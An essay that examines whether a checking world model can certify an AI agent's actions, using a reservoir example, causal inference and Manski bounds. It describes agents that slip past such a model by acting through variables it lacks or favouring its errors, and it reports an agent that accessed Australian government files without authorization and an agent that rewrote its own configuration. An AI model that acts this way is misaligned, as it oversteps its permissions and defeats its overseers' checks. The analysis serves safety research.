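# Can a world model be judged adequate for its purpose when an open-ended AI agent decides what it is asked?

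## What is adequacy for a purpose, and what must a model do to check an AI system?

Adequacy-for-purpose is a view in the philosophy of science about how to judge a model. A model here is anything that stands in for part of the world so that someone can reason about it or experiment on it, such as a set of equations, a computer simulation or a laboratory mouse. On this view, an evaluator can judge whether using a model in a given context is very likely to achieve a given goal, but not whether the model is good or bad outright. For example, a street map that doesn't show hills works well for a driver but badly for a drainage engineer, and both can judge this without settling whether the map is true.

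The view matters to AI safety because some researchers want to use a model to check an AI system's actions before it takes them. The system proposes an action, the model predicts its effects, and the action goes ahead only if the prediction meets a safety standard. Somebody has to decide whether the model is good enough for this job, which is unusual because the system being checked chooses the actions whose effects the model must predict.

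### Why evaluators test a claim about the model

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz warned in *Science* that modellers were speaking too confidently of "verified" and "validated" simulations. They argued that nobody can establish with certainty that a model's assumptions are true, and that a good match with observations can only partly confirm the model.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks that even talk of confirming the model invites overconfidence. Modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false as a description of the world, because they have left out some processes, simplified others, and sometimes included things that do not exist. It therefore makes little sense to look for evidence that the description is true. Also, if users treat a good match as support for the model in general, they will trust its other results too, including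 those that the simplifications have distorted.

Parker therefore shifts the evaluator's task to testing a hypothesis of the form "this model is adequate for this purpose". How well the model fits data counts as evidence for or against that hypothesis. Parker (2009) had made the same shift for climate models a decade earlier, in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*. She conceded that it may sound trivial but argued that it complicates evaluation considerably. For example, a model's past successes may count for little once the purpose changes.

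A purpose here is a goal, and the goals people set for models tend to be narrow. Parker's recurring example is a model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The people who commissioned such work have the practical aims of flood protection and fresh water, while the model's narrower task is to predict roughly how various water policies would affect the region. Likewise, the owners of a model that checks an AI system want to avoid harm, and the model contributes by getting certain predictions right.

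### Parker's two definitions

Under the first definition, a model is adequate in an instance of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same scientist would often reach wrong conclusions about other changes in the climate when using it in a similar way.

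The second definition concerns a type of occasion, which Parker calls a context of use. A model is adequate in a context of use if its users are very likely to achieve the purpose on occasions of that type. Certifying an AI system in advance requires this second definition, because success on one occasion may be luck and is known only afterwards.

Parker illustrates adequacy for purpose with a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the US coast. The model's purpose is to predict whether the surge at particular places will exceed preset danger levels during a 48-hour forecast period. The context consists of forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, the procedure they follow, and the usual circumstances, such as a climate like today's and computers that have power. If the model is adequate in that context, forecasters who follow the procedure are very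 likely to predict correctly whether the surge will exceed those levels. Adequacy depends on what would happen if they used the model, so a model can be adequate before anyone has used it.

Parker doesn't put a number on "very likely". In a footnote, she writes that how likely success must be depends on things like how important it is to achieve the purpose.

Five things together define the problem a model has to solve: the target it represents, the user, the method of use, the circumstances, and the goal. Most philosophical writing on models has dealt with the first, asking when a model represents its target well. Parker argues that the other four can make a model inadequate on their own. In one of her examples, a simulation forecasts badly because it contains an idealisation that amplifies the errors modellers commonly make when they estimate starting conditions from data. The same simulation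 may work well for people who estimate starting conditions in a different way. A change of user or method can thus make an adequate model inadequate, even though its equations and the target stay the same.

Errors also interact. A large error in one component does no damage if another component reliably cancels it, so an evaluator often cannot judge the parts of a model separately. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) makes the related argument that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because an error at any stage from the first observation to the final feedback can lead to an unsafe decision.

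### Direct and indirect tests

The most straightforward way to test a claim of adequacy is to use the model on a sample of the occasions the claim covers. For the storm-surge model, forecasters would follow their usual procedure during a number of hurricanes and count how often they were right about the thresholds. Parker calls this direct testing. The strength of the test depends on the size of the sample and how its cases were selected. Success on a random sample of those occasions supports the claim better than success on a run of easy storms.

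Often evaluators cannot or should not do this. For example, scientists who model how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a nuclear reactor do not want to wait for a breach to learn whether the model works. They can test it indirectly, by checking how well it simulates the spread of other materials in other places for which they have observations. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the two situations resemble each other. If the tests took place over simple terrain and the reactor stands in complicated terrain, success in the tests may give only weak support. Parker admits that it can be quite hard to say how much a model's performance in one context indicates about its performance in another.

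People cannot directly test a model's predictions about several courses of action when they will take at most one of them. The Rhine delta study faced this problem. According to Parker, the modellers checked whether their simulation put key lakes on the correct side of damage thresholds in past years. They also changed the dikes in the simulation and asked whether experts found the resulting fall in flood damage plausible. After the model passed a series of such checks, they concluded that it was adequate, but they did not explain why these particular checks were enough. The second kind of check relies on the experts' experience of dikes, so it would be less informative for a measure that no expert had seen tried.

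Critics have questioned whether a standard so hard to apply is useful. The philosopher Joel Katzav raised this doubt about climate models and proposed asking only whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replies that identifying real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one than accurate prediction. Evaluators who cannot show that a model is adequate for one goal can look for a related goal for which they can, though she does not promise that they will find one. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists scarce observations, opaque models and interacting errors among the obstacles, and accepts that evaluators sometimes cannot reach a confident conclusion. Other philosophers have applied the idea to models that guide decisions. For example, *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (Winsberg and Harvard, 2024) examines how modellers determine adequacy in three cases from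 the atmospheric sciences.

### A model as gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) gave the proposal to check AI systems against a model in this way its general form, bringing several earlier research agendas under one name and definition. The paper starts from the limits of testing. People who probe an AI system for failures can miss serious ones. Every test also assumes that its inputs resemble those the system will meet in use, and a deceptive system might notice the difference and behave well only during tests. The paper adds that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that the inputs will shift.

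Their alternative has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. It has to answer queries about what would happen as a result of a given output from the AI.
- The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable, or how probable they may be.
- The verifier shows, in a form that others can audit, whether the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

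No output reaches the world until the verifier has approved it. The AI system can remain a black box, since the guarantee does not depend on understanding how it works. Many AI systems plan with their own world model, so we call the gatekeeper's world model the checking model.

A flawless proof that a system is safe according to the world model doesn't prevent harm if the world does something the model rules out. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this and give a simple bound. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved that a system meets its specification over $n$ steps. Then the system will meet it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one step a day for a year and $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand, the bound guarantees only 69%. A 99.9% guarantee requires a model that is wrong on about one day in a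 thousand years. The bound is pessimistic, because most wrong predictions would do no harm, but it gives an idea of what "very likely" might have to mean when the stakes are high.

Nobody could build a model that is right about everything, and Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world"; how much detail is adequate depends on the safety specification and on the AI system's context of use. The model may omit properties that are not in the specification, and it may be imprecise about those it includes. They do not cite Parker, but this is a claim of adequacy for a purpose, even in its use of the phrase "context of use". The purpose is to reach a correct verdict on whether the AI system meets the specification. They add that the model should cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the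 side of caution.

The main programme pursuing the proposal has changed direction since 2024. David Dalrymple directed that programme, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the scheme. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, who in *Safeguarded AI* judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before and directs the funding to verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. The checking arrangement is still among the later applications. Ammann describes certified systems made of a controller, a monitor and a backup, and lists water and wastewater operations as a possible application.

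### A reservoir with ten levels and four gate settings

An invented example from that field defines the terms precisely. An AI agent runs the gates of a dam. Each morning it reads the water level (the state), which takes one of ten values, and chooses one of four gate settings (the action), from closed to fully open. At level 10, water runs over the top of the dam, and this overflow is the harm to avoid.

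A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Open the gates fully at level 7 and above, and otherwise keep them closed" is a policy. Even counting only policies without randomness, there are $4^{10}$, a little over a million.

The checking model is a table. For each of the 40 combinations of level and setting it gives the probability of each level the next morning. The specification says that the probability of an overflow within a year must stay below one in a thousand. To apply it, write $m(s' \mid s,a)$ for the model's probability that tomorrow's level is $s'$, given level $s$ and setting $a$ today, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy chooses $a$ at level $s$. Let $h_k(s)$ be the probability of an overflow within $k$ days of starting at level $s$. At level 10 this is always 1. At any lower level $h_0(s)$ is 0,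 and

$$h_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} m(s' \mid s,a)\, h_{k-1}(s').$$

The risk over $k$ days is thus an average of the risks over $k-1$ days, taken over tomorrow's possible water levels. The verifier applies this rule 365 times and compares the result with the limit.

*Dam Management in the Era of Climate Change* (2025) describes the manager's dilemma, which is that a lower reservoir is less likely to overtop but more likely to run short. People need the water, so the manager can't solve the problem by keeping the gates open all year. The agent's job is to find policies that keep both risks low, perhaps ones no operator has thought of.

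Some real systems closely resemble this toy example. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test environments for learning agents, includes a dam that the agent must operate to meet daily demand without overflow. The historical data for the dam come from the decisions of human experts. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) presents a controller that learns in simulation to operate sluice gates on the Danish west coast. One of its safety requirements forbids using the gates when the water levels on the two sides differ by a metre or more.

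Reservoir models also show that adequacy depends on the purpose. The model in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is used to schedule hydroelectric power at low cost. It caps the water level at the reservoir's maximum, so a flood and an exactly full reservoir end at the same level. This simplification may be harmless when calculating the cost of fuel and unmet demand, but a verifier looking for overflows could not detect them from that water level.

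The checking model in the toy case represents overflow. Engineers validated it on about 3,650 daily entries from ten years, each giving the water level, the gate setting and the next morning's level, and its predictions matched what happened. In Parker's terms, this directly tested the claim that the model is adequate for predicting overflow while human operators set the gates. Once the agent takes over, the river, the dam and the table of probabilities stay the same, but the gate settings come from a policy the agent has chosen, and it may choose another next month. The question is whether anyone can still establish that the model is adequate for its purpose, firmly enough to support a safety certificate, when an open-ended agent decides what the model is asked.

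## What changes when an agent's choices decide the questions?

Engineers who certify the reservoir model have to know which predictions the certificate covers, so it helps to define exactly what a question to the model is. A question is a triple $(s,a,o)$: a situation $s$, an action or plan $a$, and an outcome $o$ that the asker wants to know about. One example is "If the water is at level 6 and the gates stay closed, what will the level be tomorrow morning?" Another is "If the water is at level 6 and the agent follows this schedule until December, will the dam overflow?"

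The safety specification largely settles $o$. The agent's policy settles the other two parts, because it determines which situations come about and what the agent proposes in them. Write $O$ for the outcomes that matter to the specification. A policy $\pi$ then generates the set of questions

$$Q(\pi) = \{(s,a,o) : \pi \text{ can lead to } s,\ \pi(a \mid s) > 0,\ o \in O\}.$$

If the agent may adopt any policy in a set $\Pi$, the model has to cope with the union of these sets:

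$$Q(\Pi) = \bigcup_{\pi \in \Pi} Q(\pi).$$

For the reservoir, this union of questions looks small. Level 10 is already an overflow, which leaves nine levels and four gate settings, or 36 questions about the next day. A policy without randomness picks one setting for each level, so it raises at most nine of them. The million or so policies together raise no more than 36, so engineers who had checked the model's answer to each question against the river would seem to have covered anything the agent might do.

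Outside toy cases, even listing the union is hard. To know which situations a policy can lead to, engineers have to predict its effects, and they would normally use the model they are trying to evaluate to do that.

### Three ways for a question to be new

The simplest new question is about an untried gate setting. Suppose the human operators never opened the gates fully at level 3, because that would have wasted water. The table still gives probabilities for that combination, perhaps from a formula for flow through the gates, but the records contain no day that could be used to check them. The engineers can at least find this gap by counting the recorded days for each of the 36 combinations.

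An untried sequence of settings is harder to spot. Suppose the gate motors overheat when the gates swing between closed and fully open for several days running, and a gate then jams. Each day of such a plan may pair a level and a setting that occur together hundreds of times in the records. The verifier calculates the plan's risk by chaining the daily probabilities, which is correct only if tomorrow depends on nothing but today's level and setting (the Markov property). The temperature of the motors breaks that assumption, so the table can be right about every ordinary day and still give the wrong risk for the plan. Testing every plan isn't realistic either. A week allows $4^7 = 16{,}384$ sequences of gate settings, but ten years contain only about 3,650 overlapping weeks, so more than three quarters of the possible sequences have never been tried.

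The agent can also act through a variable that the model lacks. Suppose it messages the farmers who draw water from the reservoir and persuades them to delay irrigation for a month. Water that would have gone to the fields stays behind the dam. The table has no entry for farmers' demand, and its probabilities reflect how much water they took over the past ten years. The table can't answer "what happens if the agent sends this message?" because a message is not one of its four actions. The correct answers to the 36 familiar questions also change, but the verifier still uses the old probabilities to approve gate settings.

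A strict gatekeeper of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe would stop the message, since no output may reach the world without approval. But farmers also watch the river. Using only the gates, the agent could release little water in spring, which might lead many of them to plant crops that need less.

### An agent that went beyond its task

An agent can take actions that people did not anticipate when they set its task. In June 2026, according to OpenAI, its models accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). The agent was reportedly doing health research (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). The government says the agent opened public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*,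 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to be in the files (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The government has since planned a dedicated AI regulator with significant penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Nobody has reported that OpenAI ran this agent behind a checking model, so the case doesn't test one, but it does suggest what such a model would have needed. For a research task, a developer might build a model that predicts what data the portal will return for a given request. A request for an internal file has the same form as a request for a published table, so in that model it would just be an untried action, and the model might even predict the returned file correctly. But the request was harmful because the agent didn't have permission to make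 it. A model that tracks data and ignores access rights leaves out the variable that determines the verdict.

The agent may also have changed the system it was using. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that Albanese alleged the agent wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September, and OpenAI's published account did not confirm it.

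### Why the type of use will not stay fixed

Even if no question is new, an agent can make an adequate model inadequate by changing how often each question comes up. Parker gives no formula for her second definition, adequacy in a context of use, but one way to express it is to let $w(q)$ be the share of occasions on which question $q$ comes up, and to let $c(q)$ be 1 if the model's answer is good enough for a correct verdict and 0 if it isn't. The model is then adequate in that context if

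$$\sum_q w(q)\,c(q) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the rate of failure that the evaluator will tolerate.

In her storm-surge example, the weights $w(q)$ come from the weather, because forecasters don't choose which hurricanes approach the coast and their forecasts don't affect the storms' paths. At the dam, the weights come from the policy. Suppose the table is right about everything except closed gates at level 9, where it understates how fast the water rises. Human operators closed the gates at level 9 on only four days in ten years, too few to expose the error, so the table gave good answers on 99.9% of days. An agent that values stored water might close them at that level one day in four, and the share of good answers would drop to 75%. This can happen even if the agent isn't looking for the error, although an agent that optimises against the model may well be drawn to it.

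In Parker's terms, the agent is arguably not a user of the checking model, since the engineers and their verifier run it. But the agent can change the method, the circumstances and the target. It changes the method if it starts submitting month-long plans when the engineers tested the model on daily decisions. It changes the circumstances if it keeps the reservoir fuller than any operator did. It changes the target if it persuades the farmers.

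Under the definition, a certifier can choose the type of use that suits them. They could define it narrowly, as use by this agent with the policy it has this month. Engineers can then estimate the weights, but the certificate lapses as soon as the policy changes. A very narrow type also makes it more likely that a model is adequate only by coincidence. Parker thinks such a coincidence is unlikely across a whole context, but she assumes that the context covers more than a few possible occasions.

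The other option is a broad type, "whatever policy in $\Pi$ the agent adopts". This type has no natural weights, because nobody knows how often the agent will adopt each policy. On a cautious reading, the inequality must hold for every policy in $\Pi$. This is much stricter than requiring the model to be right on most occasions, because a single bad answer violates the inequality if some policy raises that question often enough.

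### When the questions keep changing

How long a narrow certificate lasts depends on how the agent's behaviour develops. The most awkward case is an agent that goes on surprising the people who certified it, which is roughly what researchers mean by open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which may be anything from aircraft designs to policies. After seeing the first $t$ of them, an observer has a statistical model that predicts later ones. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how badly the model from time $t$ predicts the artifact at time $T$. The system shows novelty if

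$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at time $t$, then whichever later artifact they consider, a still later one will be harder for them to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that an observer who has watched for longer always predicts a given artifact better. An open-ended system meets both conditions.

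A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise, and nothing gets harder to predict after that. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the observer may keep being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the observer. A student of aerospace engineering could find a series of aircraft designs both novel and learnable, while a mouse could learn nothing from them.

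The paper's examples include AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. During training it kept finding policies that could defeat even people who had studied its earlier ones. AlphaGo had a fixed goal, so a system can be open-ended without seeking novelty for its own sake, and a dam agent whose only goals are to save water and avoid floods could qualify. The example also shows that open-endedness does not by itself make a model inadequate, because the rules of Go determine exactly which position follows from any move, even one nobody could have predicted. The dam's table is less reliable than the rules of Go, and the agent's surprising choices may fall where the table is wrong.

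An agent may also stop being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because both the tasks and the agent's neural network were too limited. A dam agent that can only choose among a million or so gate policies would presumably level off too. An agent that can also write to farmers, officials and equipment suppliers has far more room to surprise people. If it keeps surprising them for a year, that could undermine a one-year certificate even if its novelty levels off later.

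Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition to argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They treat safety as something that changes over time. If $M_t$ is what the observer has learned by time $t$ and $h$ measures harm, the estimated risk of a later artifact $A$ is

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t].$$

An artifact is acceptably safe if this estimate is at most $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time if an earlier artifact passes and a later one doesn't, that is, if there are moments $t < t' < t^*$ such that $R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon$ but $R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$.

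This formula leaves out the worst case. Both estimates use $M_t$, so an observer who calculated them at time $t$ would already see that the later artifact was too risky, and could issue a shorter certificate. With the farmers, the real risk of an overflow goes up, but the estimate stays below $\epsilon$ because the model has no variable for demand. The engineers could not detect the increase through any calculation with the existing model.

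Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, but they see early signs of open-endedness in current agents. They cite an agent, OpenClaw, that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A certificate for the agent's original policy could have stopped being valid in that time without anyone knowing.

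### When those who build a model do not choose its uses

The engineers who built the table can't know what an agent will want from it years later, just as scientists who publish data can't know how others will use it. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, argue that people should judge data, like models, by whether they are adequate for particular purposes. For example, a rain gauge misses some rain when it's windy, so its records may be good enough to estimate a year's rainfall to within 10% but not to within 5%, unless the user also has wind measurements and an equation to correct for the loss.

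Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can fail to be a good tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separated from the people who use them. Wallis's example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of data on communities of microbes.

Bokulich and Parker offer two ideas that might soften the objection. Evaluators can try to work out the range of purposes a dataset could serve. They can also call a dataset adequate for a user if, given that user's resources, there is some coherent way to achieve the purpose with it. That standard is reasonable for an archive, but a safety certificate has to hold for every way the agent might use the model, not just one.

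Wallis's challenge applies only partly to the dam. The specification fixes the purpose, a correct verdict on overflow, and leaves open only the situations and actions. The verifier also receives each question before the agent acts, so the engineers can leave some of the evaluation until a question arrives. A laboratory that publishes data, by contrast, may never hear of the studies that use them. But the engineers are worse off in another way. A microbiologist who downloads a dataset can judge whether it suits the study, and usually has good reason to judge honestly. At the dam, the agent under examination chooses the questions, so the engineers can't leave it to judge whether the model suits them.

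## Can a model validated on records say what a new action would do?

The dam's log covers some of the 36 combinations of water level and gate setting on hundreds of days. But the operators chose the settings using weather forecasts, and opened the gates when they expected trouble. If the log leaves out what they knew, a model can match it perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when someone else chooses a setting, even one that the log records hundreds of times.

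### Seeing an open gate and opening one

The question "How often does the dam overflow on days when the gate is open?" is about records, and statisticians write its answer as $P(\text{overflow} \mid \text{open})$. The question "How often would the dam overflow if someone opened the gate?" is interventional, which means it is about an action imposed from outside, regardless of what usually leads to that action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes its answer as $P(\text{overflow} \mid do(\text{open}))$. A verifier needs this second quantity because the agent will set the gate instead of the operators.

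Even in everyday cases, a model that fits past records may not predict what a new action would do. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop owner who wants to know what will happen if they double a price. The owner can't work this out from sales data alone, because customers will change their behaviour in response to the new price.

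A simplified dam shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is one gate, either open or closed, and that overflows are far more common than at any real dam, to keep the arithmetic easy. Storms come on 20% of days. The operators see the forecast and open the gate on 90% of stormy days and 5% of calm ones. On a stormy day the chance of an overflow is 10% with the gate open and 50% with it closed. On a calm day it is 0% with the gate open and 1% with it closed. Over 10,000 days this gives:

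| Weather | Gate | Days | Overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Open | 1,800 | 180 |
| Storm | Closed | 200 | 100 |
| Calm | Open | 400 | 0 |
| Calm | Closed | 7,600 | 76 |

The log records the gate and the overflows but not the forecast. It shows 180 overflows on the 2,200 days the gate was open (8.2%) and 176 on the 7,800 days it was closed (2.3%). Opening the gate lowers the risk in both kinds of weather, but from the log it seems to more than triple the risk. The dam would overflow on $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 0\% = 2.0\%$ of days if the gate were always open, and on $0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 10.8\%$ if it were always closed.

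The storm is a confounder, a factor that influences both the operators' choice and what follows. Most of the open days were stormy and almost none of the closed days were, so the log mixes the effect of the gate with the effect of the weather. Opening the gate looks dangerous because the operators, who were doing their job well, opened it mostly during storms.

A model that reproduces the log would lead the verifier to reject opening the gate and approve closing it. An agent that then kept the gate closed would raise the share of days with an overflow from 3.6% under the operators to 10.8%. The usual validation, in which engineers fit the model to half of the log and test it on the other half, would not catch the mistake, because the operators made the choices in both halves.

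### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) shows that the dam is typical. The paper represents a system by a structural causal model, which consists of the variables people record, background variables they don't, a function that determines each recorded variable from other variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. At the dam, one function is the operators' rule for the gate and another is the river's response. An intervention replaces one function with a constant. Intervening to open the gate replaces the operators' rule with "open" and leaves the function for the river's response unchanged.

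Every such model determines the answers to questions at three levels, which Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what someone could learn from records, and doing covers the effects of interventions. Imagining covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what did happen, such as whether last Tuesday's overflow would have occurred with the gate open. Accident investigators need answers of this last kind, but a safety certificate can be issued without them. The answers at higher levels determine those at lower ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes the observational level as the special case of an empty intervention, so someone who knew the result of every possible intervention would also know what the records look like.

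The causal hierarchy theorem concerns the opposite direction, from one level to the next one up. The hierarchy collapses for a system if every causal model that agrees with it at one level also agrees with it at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this almost never happens, in the sense that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of collapse. Exceptions exist, but they take up no volume in the space of models, just as a line takes up no area in a plane.

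For the step from seeing to doing there are no exceptions at all. Whatever the system, some other system would produce exactly the same records and respond differently to an intervention. One way to construct it is to let a single hidden variable drive everything. For the dam, this gives a model in which some unknown factor causes both the operators' choices and the overflows, and the gate does nothing. It reproduces the log exactly. So do the model that ignores the weather and the correct one, although they recommend opposite actions:

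| Model that fits the log | Overflow if always open | Overflow if always closed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gate matters | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| The gate has no effect | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Storms affect both the gate and overflows | 2.0% | 10.8% |

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example with the same reversal. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Only they develop a certain symptom, and doctors who see it usually prescribe a drug that helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug looks beneficial in the records because the doctors, like the dam's operators, were choosing sensibly when to use it.

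The theorem guarantees that records cannot settle every interventional question, but they may still settle the one an engineer cares about. It also doesn't measure how wrong an answer could be. It covers only inference from records alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues spend the rest of their chapter on what a researcher can infer after adding assumptions about which variables affect which.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions can be missing from a description that answers every observational question. In the family of systems it studies, a description of constant length is enough for the observational questions, but the interventional ones require a description whose length in bits grows with the square of the number of variables. The gap remains even with infinite observational data. The family was specially built, so the result shows that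 such a gap is possible but not how common it is.

### An action nobody took and a cause nobody recorded

Records can fail to determine an action's effect for two different reasons. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves this with two pairs of very small worlds.

In one pair of worlds, the people who generate the data always take action 0, and the outcome is always 0. Action 1 would also lead to 0 in one world, but would lead to 1 in the other. Since nobody takes action 1, both worlds produce the same data. This pair violates positivity, the condition that people sometimes took every action of interest in every relevant situation. Positivity also fails for the reservoir setting that nobody tried at level 3.

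In the other pair, people take both actions equally often, so positivity holds. They toss a coin, which the records omit, and take action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In the first world, the outcome always matches the action. In the second, the coin is a confounder because it also sets the outcome, which is 1 on heads and 0 on tails. In both worlds, half the entries show action 1 with outcome 1, and the other half show action 0 with outcome 0. But if someone forces action 1, the outcome is always 1 in the first world and is 1 only half the time in the second.

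Engineers can find a lack of positivity by counting, as they did for the 36 combinations, but counting can't reveal a confounder, because the log looks complete. At the simplified dam, for example, the operators opened the gate on 2,200 days, which would ordinarily be ample coverage.

Yu also calculates how much reward a learner can lose by not knowing what an untried action would do. Suppose action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, and the untried action 1 gives 1 in a good world and 0 in a bad one. A learner that has only the records must behave the same way in both worlds. If it takes action 1 with probability $p$, its expected reward falls short of the best possible by $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)$ in the good world and by $\tfrac{1}{2}p$ in the bad one. Whatever $p$ is, at least one of these losses is 1/4 or more. A learner that imitates the records never takes action 1, so its worst-case loss is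 1/2. A single trial of action 1 removes the loss, because it reveals which world the learner is in.

Testing an action this way is less promising at a dam. One trial is enough in Yu's example because the action always has the same outcome in a given world. A river can respond differently to the same action, so engineers would need many trials, and a trial of a dangerous action may itself cause the flood that the certificate was supposed to rule out.

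More data of the same kind doesn't help either. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) separates statistical uncertainty, which comes from noisy, limited data and imperfect models, from causal unidentifiability, which may remain even with infinite data. An error bar usually reflects only statistical uncertainty. After 10,000 days, the engineers' estimate of 8.2% for open days would have a narrow error bar but would still be the wrong number for their purpose.

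The problem also arises for software agents. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, consider agents that coordinate several services, such as payment and shipping in an online shop. An agent may see many payment updates followed by shipments and learn the pattern accurately, yet predict the wrong result when it changes the payment itself. For a simple linear model with a hidden common cause, they prove that even the best possible observational predictor has a squared error of at least

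$$\gamma^2 \lVert V\mu \rVert^2$$

when the agent intervenes. Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the hidden cause's influence, $V$ describes how it enters the service in question, and $\mu$ is the shift in its average between seeing the action and setting it. The error then travels to other services. Depending on how they are connected, it may grow, shrink or cancel out. A verifier that calculates risk by chaining predictions, as at the dam, could inherit errors in a similar way.

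### What the records do establish

The records still rule some answers out. To see which, split the days into those on which the operators chose setting $a$ and those on which they chose something else. On the former, the log shows what $a$ led to. On the latter, nobody knows what $a$ would have led to, but the answer lies somewhere between "never an overflow" and "always an overflow". The probability of harm if someone sets $a$ every day therefore satisfies

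$$P(\text{harm}, a) \;\le\; P(\text{harm} \mid do(a)) \;\le\; P(\text{harm}, a) + 1 - P(a).$$

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They assume nothing about why the operators chose as they did. At the simplified dam, the gate was open on 22% of days, and on 1.8% of all days it was open and the dam overflowed. The bounds for opening are therefore 1.8% and $1.8\% + 78\% = 79.8\%$. The figures for the closed gate follow in the same way:

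| Setting | Share of days | Overflow in the log | True effect | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 22% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% to 79.8% |
| Closed | 78% | 2.3% | 10.8% | 1.8% to 23.8% |
| Never tried | 0% | none | unknown | 0% to 100% |

The true effects necessarily lie within the bounds, but the misleading figures from the log do too, so this check does not rule out the model that ranks the two settings wrongly. The engineers also cannot tell from the bounds which setting is safer, because the two ranges overlap.

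The width of each range is $1 - P(a)$, the share of days on which the operators did something else. More days of the same kind would make the endpoints more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. This makes the bounds almost useless for granting a certificate. If the limit is a 1% chance of overflow a day, the upper bound can fall below it only if the operators chose that setting on more than 99% of days. Without further assumptions, engineers can certify only what people were already doing nearly all the time, but the agent was meant to find something better. Engineers could still use the upper bound as a cautious estimate, but for the safer action it is 79.8%, so they would reject that action.

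The range is wider for plans that last several days, because operators rarely follow any particular sequence of actions. If they followed a given seven-day schedule in one week out of a thousand, the range for that schedule is 99.9 percentage points wide.

### Refuting a simulator without certifying it

A range too wide to certify a model can still refute one. If a model predicts that the dam would overflow on 30% of days with the gate always closed, it is wrong whatever the operators knew, because the upper bound from the log is 23.8%.

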